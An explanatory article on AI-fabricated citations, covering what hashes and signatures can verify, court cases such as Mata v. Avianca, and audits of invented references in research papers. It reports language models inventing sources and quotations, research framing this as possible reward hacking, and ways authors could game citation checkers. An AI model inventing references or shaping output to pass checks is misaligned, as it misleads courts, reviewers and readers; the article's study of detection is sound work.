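# Cryptographically verifiable citation as a check on fabricated sources from AI

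## What a citation claims, how AI gets it wrong, and what a hash or signature shows

A citation points readers to the source of a statement so that they can check it. Readers usually trust it without checking. That did limited harm when convincing fakes took some effort to invent, but a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) can produce an author, title, volume and page number for a work that does not exist. People have submitted such references to journals and courts, most famously in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations.

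Cryptographically verifiable citation is one proposed defence. The writer's software saves a copy of the source, stores a short value computed from that copy alongside the quotation, and may add a digital signature. Anyone can then use a program to check whether the text has changed. How much this helps depends on what is wrong with the citation.

### Five claims in one line

Here is the sort of line a lawyer might put in a brief. The case is imaginary.

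> A carrier that stays silent has not agreed to new terms. *Harlow v. Denby Freight Co.*, 512 F.3d 641, 647 (9th Cir. 2008) ("silence alone is not assent").

The numbers mean that the case should begin on page 641 of volume 512 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and that the quoted words should appear on page 647. The first parenthesis gives the court and the year. Whoever files this citation claims five things: the case exists, these details are right, the opinion contains the quoted words, those words support the sentence about carriers, and no later court has overruled the case. For a scientific paper, the last claim would be that the journal has not retracted it.

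If no such case exists, the line is a *fabricated citation*. Liu and colleagues give a real example from Nevada, where a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. Citations to statutes can also be fabricated. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of errors by legal AI agents, gives the example of a model citing Article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles.

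A citation with *wrong details* leads to a real work but misdescribes it, say by giving page 511 for words on page 514. Such errors can be hard to distinguish from fabrication. A Pennsylvania attorney, for instance, cited one case by name but gave the database number of another. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a discrepancy as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one. By that rule the Pennsylvania citation looks fabricated. Liu and colleagues put it in a separate category for mismatches between two real cases, but it fits better under wrong details because both cases exist. The classification matters when comparing published error rates, because the rates depend on the definition used. For example, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education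 papers, excuses a reference with missing authors if the rest is correct and the work is identifiable.

An *invented quotation* is text in quotation marks that does not appear in the real source it is attributed to. In a Colorado case, a plaintiff quoted a line about courts' power to "police themselves" from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain that line. An invented quotation can also preserve the source's meaning. In one test item built by Liu and colleagues, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions".

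A *distorted citation* can pass all three of those tests, as one example that involved no AI shows. A short 1980 letter to a journal reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that other authors have cited the letter more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive, and that a 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned the restriction to hospitals. An author could quote the letter word for word, with the right page, and still mislead readers.

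The fifth failure, a *stale citation*, can occur even if the citation was correct when written. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law as it stood in September 2026, and 50.7% of them cited law that had since changed. The judges had done nothing wrong, but a lawyer or a model that copies their citations today may well go wrong. Using the newest text can also be a mistake. In a 2014 case, a dead woman's sister claimed a social security payment. The section then in force excluded siblings, but the 2015 version includes them, so a model that read the current text gave the wrong answer for that case. Liu and colleagues' list of legal citation errors has no category for this.

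### Why invented references look right

A language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which. The format of a reference is easy to learn because it is extremely regular, but the facts inside it are mostly arbitrary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this distinction between things with a pattern, like spelling, and things without one, like birthdays. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong.

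They also give a lower bound on how often a newly trained model writes errors. If the model were used to sort an even mix of valid statements and plausible errors, the share of errors in its own writing would be at least about twice the share it sorted wrongly, minus two correction terms that are usually small. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, this means an error rate at least as high as the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Much the same presumably applies to rarely cited papers.

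Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that of 100 computer science references GPT-4.1 wrote from memory, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Accuracy rose with the paper's citation count, and above about 1,200 citations the model reproduced the bibliographic record almost verbatim. The model got titles and first authors right at far lower citation counts than journals and volume numbers. One wholly fake marketing reference combined author names from one real study, the start of the title from another, and the name of a real journal.

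Kalai and colleagues argue that later training also encourages guessing, because developers optimise for tests that mostly award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Naboulsi tested twelve versions of openly available models and found that asking for sources changed the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in models with assistant training than in the raw models they were built from. On whether rewards during training caused this difference, Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", since simple obedience to the request could produce the same result.

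Fabrication rates now differ so much between models that an average means little. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked the Thai statute sections that models cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of 6,157, while a small open model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, invented 53.0%. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% for somewhat older models citing medical papers, also without search. Even when a model supplied a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually kept the first author and made up the others. Statute sections are a smaller and more repetitive set than medical papers, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies.

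Retrieval changes the typical error from inventing a source to citing a real one that doesn't support the claim. A model with a search tool can copy a reference from a document instead of composing one, and with search, all 13 proprietary models in the Thai test fabricated few or no references. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had models write reports from the web. For the frontier models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims attached to them. The judge was another model and counted uncertain cases as failures, so those figures may be too low. Numbers can also be real but misattributed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) covers papers that AI research agents wrote about their own experiments. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values from the wrong run, metric or experiment.

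### What a hash shows

A hash is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from any piece of data, whether a three-letter word or a 300-page judgment. One widely used recipe, SHA-256, always gives 256 bits, which people normally write as 64 characters. The recipe is public, so everyone who runs it on the same data gets the same value. For the letters "abc" the value is:

`ba7816bf 8f01cfea 414140de 5dae2223 b00361a3 96177a9c b410ff61 f20015ad`

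Programmers use this value to test their software; it comes from the examples of NIST, the US standards institute, and appears in *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3*. To see what a small change does, compare the hashes of the single characters "1" and "2", which Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) print in *Blockchain Technology Overview*:

`6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b`

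`d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35`

The two values agree in 3 of 64 positions, where chance would give about 4. Changing one letter in a long judgment changes its hash just as much. Two different texts with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible texts than hashes, but finding a pair would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. Yaga and colleagues calculate that this would take the whole Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, about 36 trillion years.

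A matching hash shows, for practical purposes, that two copies are identical down to the last space. If whoever cited *Harlow* saved the opinion and recorded its hash, a reader can confirm years later that the saved copy is the same one. But a program can hash a forged opinion as easily as a real one, and the hash doesn't show who wrote the text or whether the saved copy ever matched the court's. Anyone who can alter both the copy and the recorded hash can replace them with a new pair that matches. Even a stray line break changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the wording changed.

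### What a signature shows

A digital signature ties data to a particular signer. The signer's software generates two linked values, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a document, the software computes the document's hash and uses the private key to create a signature from it. A reader's software then uses the public key to check the signature against the document. The check fails if anyone has changed the document since it was signed. Nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes the check without the private key.

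A valid signature therefore shows that someone with that private key signed exactly this data. Linking the key to a named person or court takes further evidence, normally a certificate from an organisation the reader already trusts. Even then, someone who stole the key could have made the signature.

What a signature shows depends on who signs. If the Ninth Circuit signed its opinions, a valid signature on *Harlow* would establish that the court issued the opinion and that the words were the court's. A lawyer's signature on the brief establishes only that the lawyer signed it, so a brief full of imaginary cases could pass every signature check. The C2PA standard's provenance manifests, which are signed records of who made a file and how, have the same limit because the document's maker usually signs them.

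### Detection and false alarms

Suppose a brief has four bad citations and six good ones, and a checking program flags three of the bad ones and two of the good ones. The program's *detection rate* is the share of bad citations that it flags, 3 out of 4, or 75%. Its *false positive rate* is the share of good citations that it wrongly flags, 2 out of 6, or 33%.

Those rates would be tolerable for this brief but impractical for one with a much smaller share of bad citations. If 10 of 1,000 citations were bad, the same program would flag seven or eight of them along with 330 good ones. A clerk would have to check about 44 false alarms for every bad citation found.

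Existing tools have this problem. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5 with legal search tools, caught 84.4% of the planted errors, but its F1 score was 55.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. If both figures pool the same citations, this implies that about 41% of the system's flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in that dataset were bad. Real briefs by competent lawyers should have far fewer bad citations, which would lower the share of correct flags further.

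### The careless author and the dishonest one

Detection rates also depend on whose citations the program is checking. Many careless authors don't check their citations but would be glad to hear about a mistake before a judge finds it. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 80% of authors had not read the full text of the papers they cited, and lawyers in trouble over AI citations have told courts that they lacked the time to check. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that a model's falsehoods can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Such errors are not designed to evade detection, so even a crude check is useful if the author runs it before filing.

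A dishonest author would also run the check, and keep adjusting the citation until it passed. If the program looks up whether the source exists, the author can cite a real source that does not support the claim. If it searches for the quotation, the author can quote half a sentence out of context, or edit the saved copy before computing the hash. A detection rate measured on accidental errors is therefore poor evidence of how well the check catches deliberate deception. The obvious countermeasure is for the reader, the court or an archive to fetch the source independently, so that the author does not control the copy. Even then, somebody has to read the passage to catch a real quotation that misleads.

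Models may fall somewhere in between. Training can favour whatever passes the check even if the model has no intent to deceive, and an evaluator who only counts references gives a fake one as much credit as a real one.

The five failures call for different checks, and hashes and signatures contribute to only some of them:

| Failure | Check that could catch it | What a hash adds | What a signature adds |
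|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Look up the work in an index or case database | Nothing; a forged source has a hash too | Proof of origin if the court or publisher signs the source; nothing if only the citing author signs |
| Wrong details | Compare each detail with the database record | Nothing | Confirms the details if the publisher's signature covers them |
| Invented quotation | Search for the quoted words in the source text | Confirms that the text searched is the text saved | Confirms whose text it is, if the publisher signs |
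| Distorted citation | Have a person or model judge whether the passage supports the claim | Keeps the passage fixed for whoever judges it | Identifies who signed the claim, without testing it |
| Stale citation | Look up later rulings, amendments or retractions | Nothing; the old copy still matches | Helps only if an authority signs a dated record of the source's current status |

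## False citations in court: what was filed, how it was caught, what followed

Most of what is known about false citations in court comes from one database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on the subject. It lists court decisions, not filings, and includes a decision if the judge discusses the use of AI at more than passing length and finds, or at least implies, that someone relied on invented material. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed the list. In late November, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334.

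### Who files them, and what is wrong with them

People without lawyers account for 885 of the US decisions and lawyers for 587. The remaining 20 or so involve expert witnesses, prosecutors, judges and others.

Charlotin also labels each decision by type of error. In a run of 50 decisions listed for 9 to 23 January 2026, 47 involved a fabricated case, 17 a misrepresented source, 10 a false quotation and 2 reliance on an overturned ruling. The counts overlap because many filings had more than one type of error, but in 26 the only error was fabrication.

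So a clerk who looked up every case would have found something wrong in 47 of those 50 filings. But distorted citations are probably much more common in filings than in the database, because a judge who can't find a case knows at once that something is wrong, while a real case cited for the wrong point looks fine until somebody reads it. The figure therefore probably overstates how many bad filings a lookup would catch.

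The database also misses false citations that no judge noticed, a larger group that Charlotin says he does not track. His coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 in England and Wales in 2026 with some AI problem, though not all of these concerned citations (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).

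Some entries may not involve AI. Courts named a specific tool in only 117 of the 587 decisions about US lawyers, and most of the others are listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In *State v. Smith* (4 December 2026), the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that they did not exist and could not explain how they got there, but denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, but did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) notes that a different tracker still listed it as an AI incident. The origin hardly matters for checking citations, because a lookup fails for an invented case whether a person or an AI invented it.

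*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Stanford policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, is the best profile of the lawyers involved. Pfefferkorn identified 129 firms behind 114 US cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Half of the firms were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases, including ChatGPT in 18.

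She does not compare these figures with the share of all lawsuits that small firms handle, so we can't tell from them whether small firms make the mistake more often. They might, because good legal databases are expensive and a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check the brief. The lawyers in two of the best-known cases blamed limited access to research databases.

### Cases that do not exist

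The first of those was *Mata v. Avianca*. Two New York lawyers were opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim, and used ChatGPT for research because their legal research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge challenged the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

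In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He found bad faith because of both the original mistake and the way they had defended it.

Searching for the names in any decent case database would have exposed the fakes, but hashing the "copies" would not have. The reader, not the citing lawyer, should therefore fetch the source.

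In a trademark case in the same court, Steven Feldman, who represented one of many defendants, filed a brief on 20 June 2025 asking the court to dismiss the claims. Two days later Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, emailed him that the brief cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and 8 real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. MacMull asked him to tell the court, and when Feldman stalled, MacMull told the court himself.

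Feldman said he had found his cases through Google and a research service called vLex, and had then put the brief through three rounds of checking by AI programs. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself, and eventually put the number of fake cases at 14 out of 60. The judge did not believe most of his explanation. If his account is true, the three automated reviews either missed the 14 fake cases or, as he suggested, introduced them.

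His next two filings also contained false citations that would have passed a badly designed checker. His written apology attributed to *Mata* a sentence that does not appear in it. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, the February 2026 opinion on his conduct, Failla reports that a Google search found the sentence in a law firm's article about *Mata*. A program that searched the whole web for the quotation would have found it there and accepted it, so a checker has to search the cited source itself.

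The other filing cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, 908 F.3d 49. Page 49 of volume 908 falls in the middle of an opinion upholding a criminal conviction. A second set of numbers in the same citation led to a dispute about the definition of retail pet stores. A lookup that checked only whether the numbers led to a real case would have passed both, so the program must also compare the case name. Feldman had meant to cite a New York case, *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender*, which his opponents had cited correctly in the pages he was answering.

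Judge Katherine Polk Failla struck the brief and entered default judgment, so Feldman's client lost without a ruling on its arguments. In October 2026 she ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

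England's leading case, *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), began with a homeless man's claim against a London council. His barrister cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers could not find them and asked for an explanation, but the law centre representing him dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A High Court judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. In June 2025 a more senior panel referred the barrister and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators. The panel concluded that the barrister had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI despite denying it. It said her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them.

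Lawyers in England continued to cite false sources after that warning. In 2026 a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. A lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service also cited a precedent that did not exist. In an insolvency case a junior solicitor quoted a nonexistent statute, and the judge read the chatbot logs to find out how it had happened.

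In all of these cases, looking up whether each cited source existed would have been enough to catch the false citations, provided the lookup compared names as well as numbers. This check is the easiest to automate and needs no cryptography.

### Real cases, invented words

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from September 2025, most of the cited cases were real, but 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer said that he had written the brief himself, asked ChatGPT to improve the writing, and run the result through other AI programs to check for errors. He had not read the final version before filing it.

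The judges found the false quotations themselves. They fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the other side had not noticed them either.

An existence lookup would have passed most of those citations. A computer could have searched each opinion for the quoted words in a fraction of a second and flagged the false quotations. Substring verification would have helped more in this case than in any other well-known court case.

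A quotation checker would be easy to evade. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Any quotation checker would pass the corrected version because it has no quotations left to check. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI.

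In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a lawyer removed fake case citations from a brief but kept the statements of law they had supported. The judge said this was no correction and called it a coverup. A citation checker can only test the citations an author includes, so removing a bad one improves the score even if the claim it supported is still false.

### A real article under the wrong name

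In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers were suing Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One of Anthropic's data scientists gave a written statement as an expert, which cited an article from *The American Statistician*. The article was real and the link worked, but the citation gave the wrong title and authors.

According to Anthropic's law firm, one of its lawyers had found the article and asked Claude to format the reference. Claude got the journal, the year and the link right but made up the rest, including the title. The firm's own check missed the errors. The publishers' lawyers searched for the made-up title and told the court that no such article existed. In May 2025 the judge struck out the part of the statement that relied on the article and said that the error damaged the credibility of the whole statement.

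The citation had wrong details, in the terms used earlier, but the expert may well have described the article fairly. A link checker would have passed the citation, but comparing its title and authors with the publisher's record would have caught the error immediately.

### Witnesses who never testified

The cases described so far involved published sources, which anyone can look up. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court dealt with a brief containing invented trial testimony. Stephen Aarons had filed it while appealing the murder conviction of his client Oscar Sandoval, who was serving life in prison. Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case papers, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". The brief described testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, including two police officers.

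The brief also attributed false testimony to three real people, including a statement by one of them that the defendant had threatened him. It misrepresented two of the court's own earlier decisions as well. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that the justices ordered Aarons in August to explain how the material, including "fictional" statements about the gunman's trousers and shirt, got into the brief.

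The court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board. It also barred him from practicing before the court until the board finishes, struck all the briefs in the appeal and gave Sandoval a public defender. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) adds that Aarons had not told his client about the false material or the contempt proceedings.

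Case databases don't contain trial testimony, so they could not have caught the four invented witnesses. Searching the trial transcript for their names would have exposed them, because the names aren't in it. False testimony attributed to real witnesses is harder to catch. Their names are in the transcript, and if the brief paraphrased the testimony, there would be no exact words to search for. Somebody would have to read what those witnesses said, or the court could require a page reference for every statement so that a reader or a program could find the passage.

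Hashing would also be useful here, because there is one official transcript, both sides need the same version, and the court could publish its hash. A hash of the computer-generated version that Aarons used would be less useful, because the hashed text would still contain any mistakes the transcription software had made.

### When the tool is made for lawyers

AI products built for legal research also carry a risk of errors. Some lawyers conclude otherwise because most cases in which the tool is known involve ChatGPT. In *United States v. Farris*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the owner of the legal database Westlaw. The court said that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

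UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *Farris* alongside a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in AI products sold to lawyers. By Vaquill's count, only 117 of the decisions about US lawyers name any tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers.

Judges have sometimes been more forgiving when the error came from a respected source. In January 2026, a lawyer's declaration in *Gharavi v. Google* cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. The court accepted that the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, found the mistake inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions. As in *Mata*, looking up the case with a tool other than the one that produced the citation would have caught the error.

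### Who notices

In *Mata*, *Flycatcher*, *Ayinde* and *Concord*, another party's lawyers pointed out the false citations. They had a reason to read the citations closely and access to the databases needed to look them up. This check works reasonably well when the other side is competent and well funded, but it fails when the other side is careless, and in *Noland* it failed even though one brief contained 21 invented quotations. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case from June 2026, both sides were at fault, which left only the judge to catch the errors.

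Judges and their clerks find some errors themselves. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the court discovered the false authorities and fined two lawyers $3,000, but spared the local lawyer, who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. But checking takes time that courts do not have. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* quotes federal figures of 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. It also reports that newer models put more citations in each document and draw them from less familiar cases, which take longer to check.

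The fee awards give a rough idea of what a false citation costs the other side. MacMull's firm was owed nearly $39,000 for work that began with one email listing the errors, although much of that must have been for dealing with Feldman afterwards. A court in Alabama ordered a lawyer to pay his opponents more than $55,000 for time spent on his AI fabrications. There is also non-financial harm. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge, Linda Kevins, on the harm to the reputations of judges to whom fake opinions are attributed.

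### How heavy the penalties are

In the October download, only 158 of the 587 decisions about US lawyers record a money penalty of more than a dollar. The median among those is $3,000, and the largest, in *Couvrette*, is $110,204. These figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's fees. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 decisions. In the January sample of 50, which includes people without lawyers, 20 record only a warning.

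Losing the right to practise probably worries lawyers more than a $3,000 fine. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suspended the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that the Alabama court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer in its case incompetent to practise. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over three filings with false citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs.

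A lawyer's conduct after the discovery seems to matter about as much as the original error. The Ninth Circuit said it might have been more lenient in *Lnu* if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the brief. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how bad the citations were. Feldman's 14 fake cases might have had only minor consequences for him if he had withdrawn the brief when MacMull first wrote to him.

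Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file false citations still win because they were right on the merits. In one Israeli case from the January sample, the winning side lost only its claim to legal costs.

It is also not clear that courts are getting tougher. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland bar association, argues that judges have run out of patience. Her own numbers, which come from Charlotin's database, don't really show that:

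| US decisions | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 524 | 668 |
| With a money penalty | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

Both shares fell by more than half. Some of the 2026 cases probably had no decision on sanctions yet, so the final figures will be higher. But the dramatic cases that make the news are not typical.

### Have sanctions deterred anyone?

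The raw count shows no sign of deterrence until 2026. US decisions involving false citations rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025, all after *Mata* had made the danger widely known.

Some of that rise reflects closer scrutiny. Charlotin only began collecting decisions in April 2025, and he now finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He also built a citation checker, which found at least two fake citations in a Kansas brief after the judge had not determined whether it contained any. He added that case to the list. Judges and opposing lawyers have presumably become more suspicious too. But closer scrutiny is unlikely to explain all of a fourteenfold rise in one year, because fake cases were already notorious in 2024 and a judge who found one then would have had good reason to write about it.

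The numbers are also small next to the number of lawsuits. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) makes this point using the Fifth Circuit's figure, taken from Charlotin, of 239 cases involving US lawyers by 18 February 2026. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many, all things considered. In July 2025, when he had 206 cases, he told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were many more. Both could be true, since even several times the recorded number would be a tiny fraction of all filings, but nobody knows how many filings contain an undetected false citation.

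The count has recently started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 decisions worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Part of this fall may only reflect a delay, because he finds some decisions late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712 at the end of December 2025. He added about 1,620 over the following eleven months, but only 1,390 of those date from 2026. The other 230 or so must be older decisions that he had not yet found. Just 86 late additions would bring the third quarter up to the present figure for the first. Late additions are less likely to explain the drop in the fourth quarter, which would end at about 200 at its current pace.

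If the fall is real, it is impressive, because lawyers are using AI more. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. That fits the test of Thai law described earlier, in which the best model invented no statute sections. But the Princeton article reports that error rates in legal citations have not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next.

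Lawyers' share of the decisions offers a crude test of whether fear of punishment has contributed. Lawyers can lose their licences and people without lawyers can't, so if sanctions were working, lawyers' share should be shrinking. In Langham's figures, lawyers were responsible in 208 of 524 US decisions in 2025 (40%) and 256 of 668 in the first seven months of 2026 (38%), which is barely a change. Other things could be hiding an effect, such as lawyers taking up AI faster than everyone else, but these figures give little evidence that deterrence has contributed.

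Warnings and earlier cases did not stop some lawyers from filing false citations. Feldman did so twice more after the court had threatened him with sanctions. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days. Aarons filed his brief long after *Mata*, and one of the justices asked him whether he ever watched the news. He told Reuters that he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate" facts.

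A penalty can only deter people who know they are taking a risk. Many of these lawyers seem to have believed their citations were fine, and most people who represent themselves have probably never heard of *Mata*. For both groups, a free lookup before filing would do more good than a larger fine afterwards. A lookup would not have helped with the subtler mistakes Hicks describes in briefs written by the strongest models. Those briefs sometimes rely on real decisions that a later court has set aside, or concede points the client did not need to give up.

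## Invented references in research papers and reports

The court figures cover only false citations that a judge noticed and wrote about. Research papers allow a better count because a program can look up every reference in millions of papers, including references nobody has complained about.

### Counting the excess

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. Three of the four collections they used hold mostly preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and the team checked a random tenth of its recent ones.

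Their program took the title from each reference and searched for it in an index that combined two open catalogues of research, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of them. A small language model then removed unmatched references that weren't to academic work, and the program re-read the remaining titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. It searched for these in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if there was a clear record of the work or if several papers had cited the same title. This method lowers the count of invented references, because it accepts invented papers that several authors have cited and real titles with made-up authors.

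Some real references still fail to match because the program misread the title or no catalogue lists the work. The rate of failed matches was roughly constant until late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier rate as their method's ordinary error and count only the excess as invented references.

| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
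|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

PubMed Central contributes the most because it is so large. The team apparently estimated its count by scaling up from a one-in-ten sample. If the trend held until December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The data stop in August, so roughly a third of that total is projected.

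This method estimates how many references are invented without identifying any of them. On arXiv, 39 more of every 10,000 references fail to match now than before ChatGPT. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 failed before and 89 fail now. The additional 39 are probably invented, but nothing shows which of the 89 they are, so an author accused over one of the 89 would more likely than not be innocent. When Zhao and colleagues describe who cites invented work, they therefore give each unmatched reference only a probability of being invented.

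References to papers that don't exist are older than language models. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) discusses one that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Tay points out that the error could have started without AI and then spread as authors copied it.

The estimate depends on the old error rate having stayed flat, and it may not have. Papers from 2025 cite newer work than papers from 2020, and catalogues take time to list new work, so some of the rise could come from real references that had not yet been indexed. The Google Scholar step should limit this. Independent evidence also suggests that AI is responsible. arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing have higher rates of invented references (a correlation of 0.44). This correlation is weak evidence on its own, since fast-moving fields probably both use more AI and cite newer papers. But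 individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also have higher rates, which is harder to explain by indexing delays.

Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references don't match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half don't match rose by 0.1. SSRN has more papers with many unmatched references, with rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points. A typical affected paper therefore looks like any other paper with one or two bad references, and most invented references get past arXiv's moderators and journals' peer reviewers. Senior authors on affected papers tended to have published less before 2023, 62% less on arXiv and 27% less in PubMed Central. Journals in the top tenth by impact had markedly lower rates, but readers could infer very little from the standing of a mid-ranked journal.

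### A much lower count in The Lancet

Maxim Topaz, whose team ran the test of 26 models described earlier, became interested in the published literature after an AI tool slipped an invented source into his own work, according to Fortune (2026). His audit appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026 and covers almost 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, report 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of those papers. (Some press coverage has 4,406, which is a misprint.)

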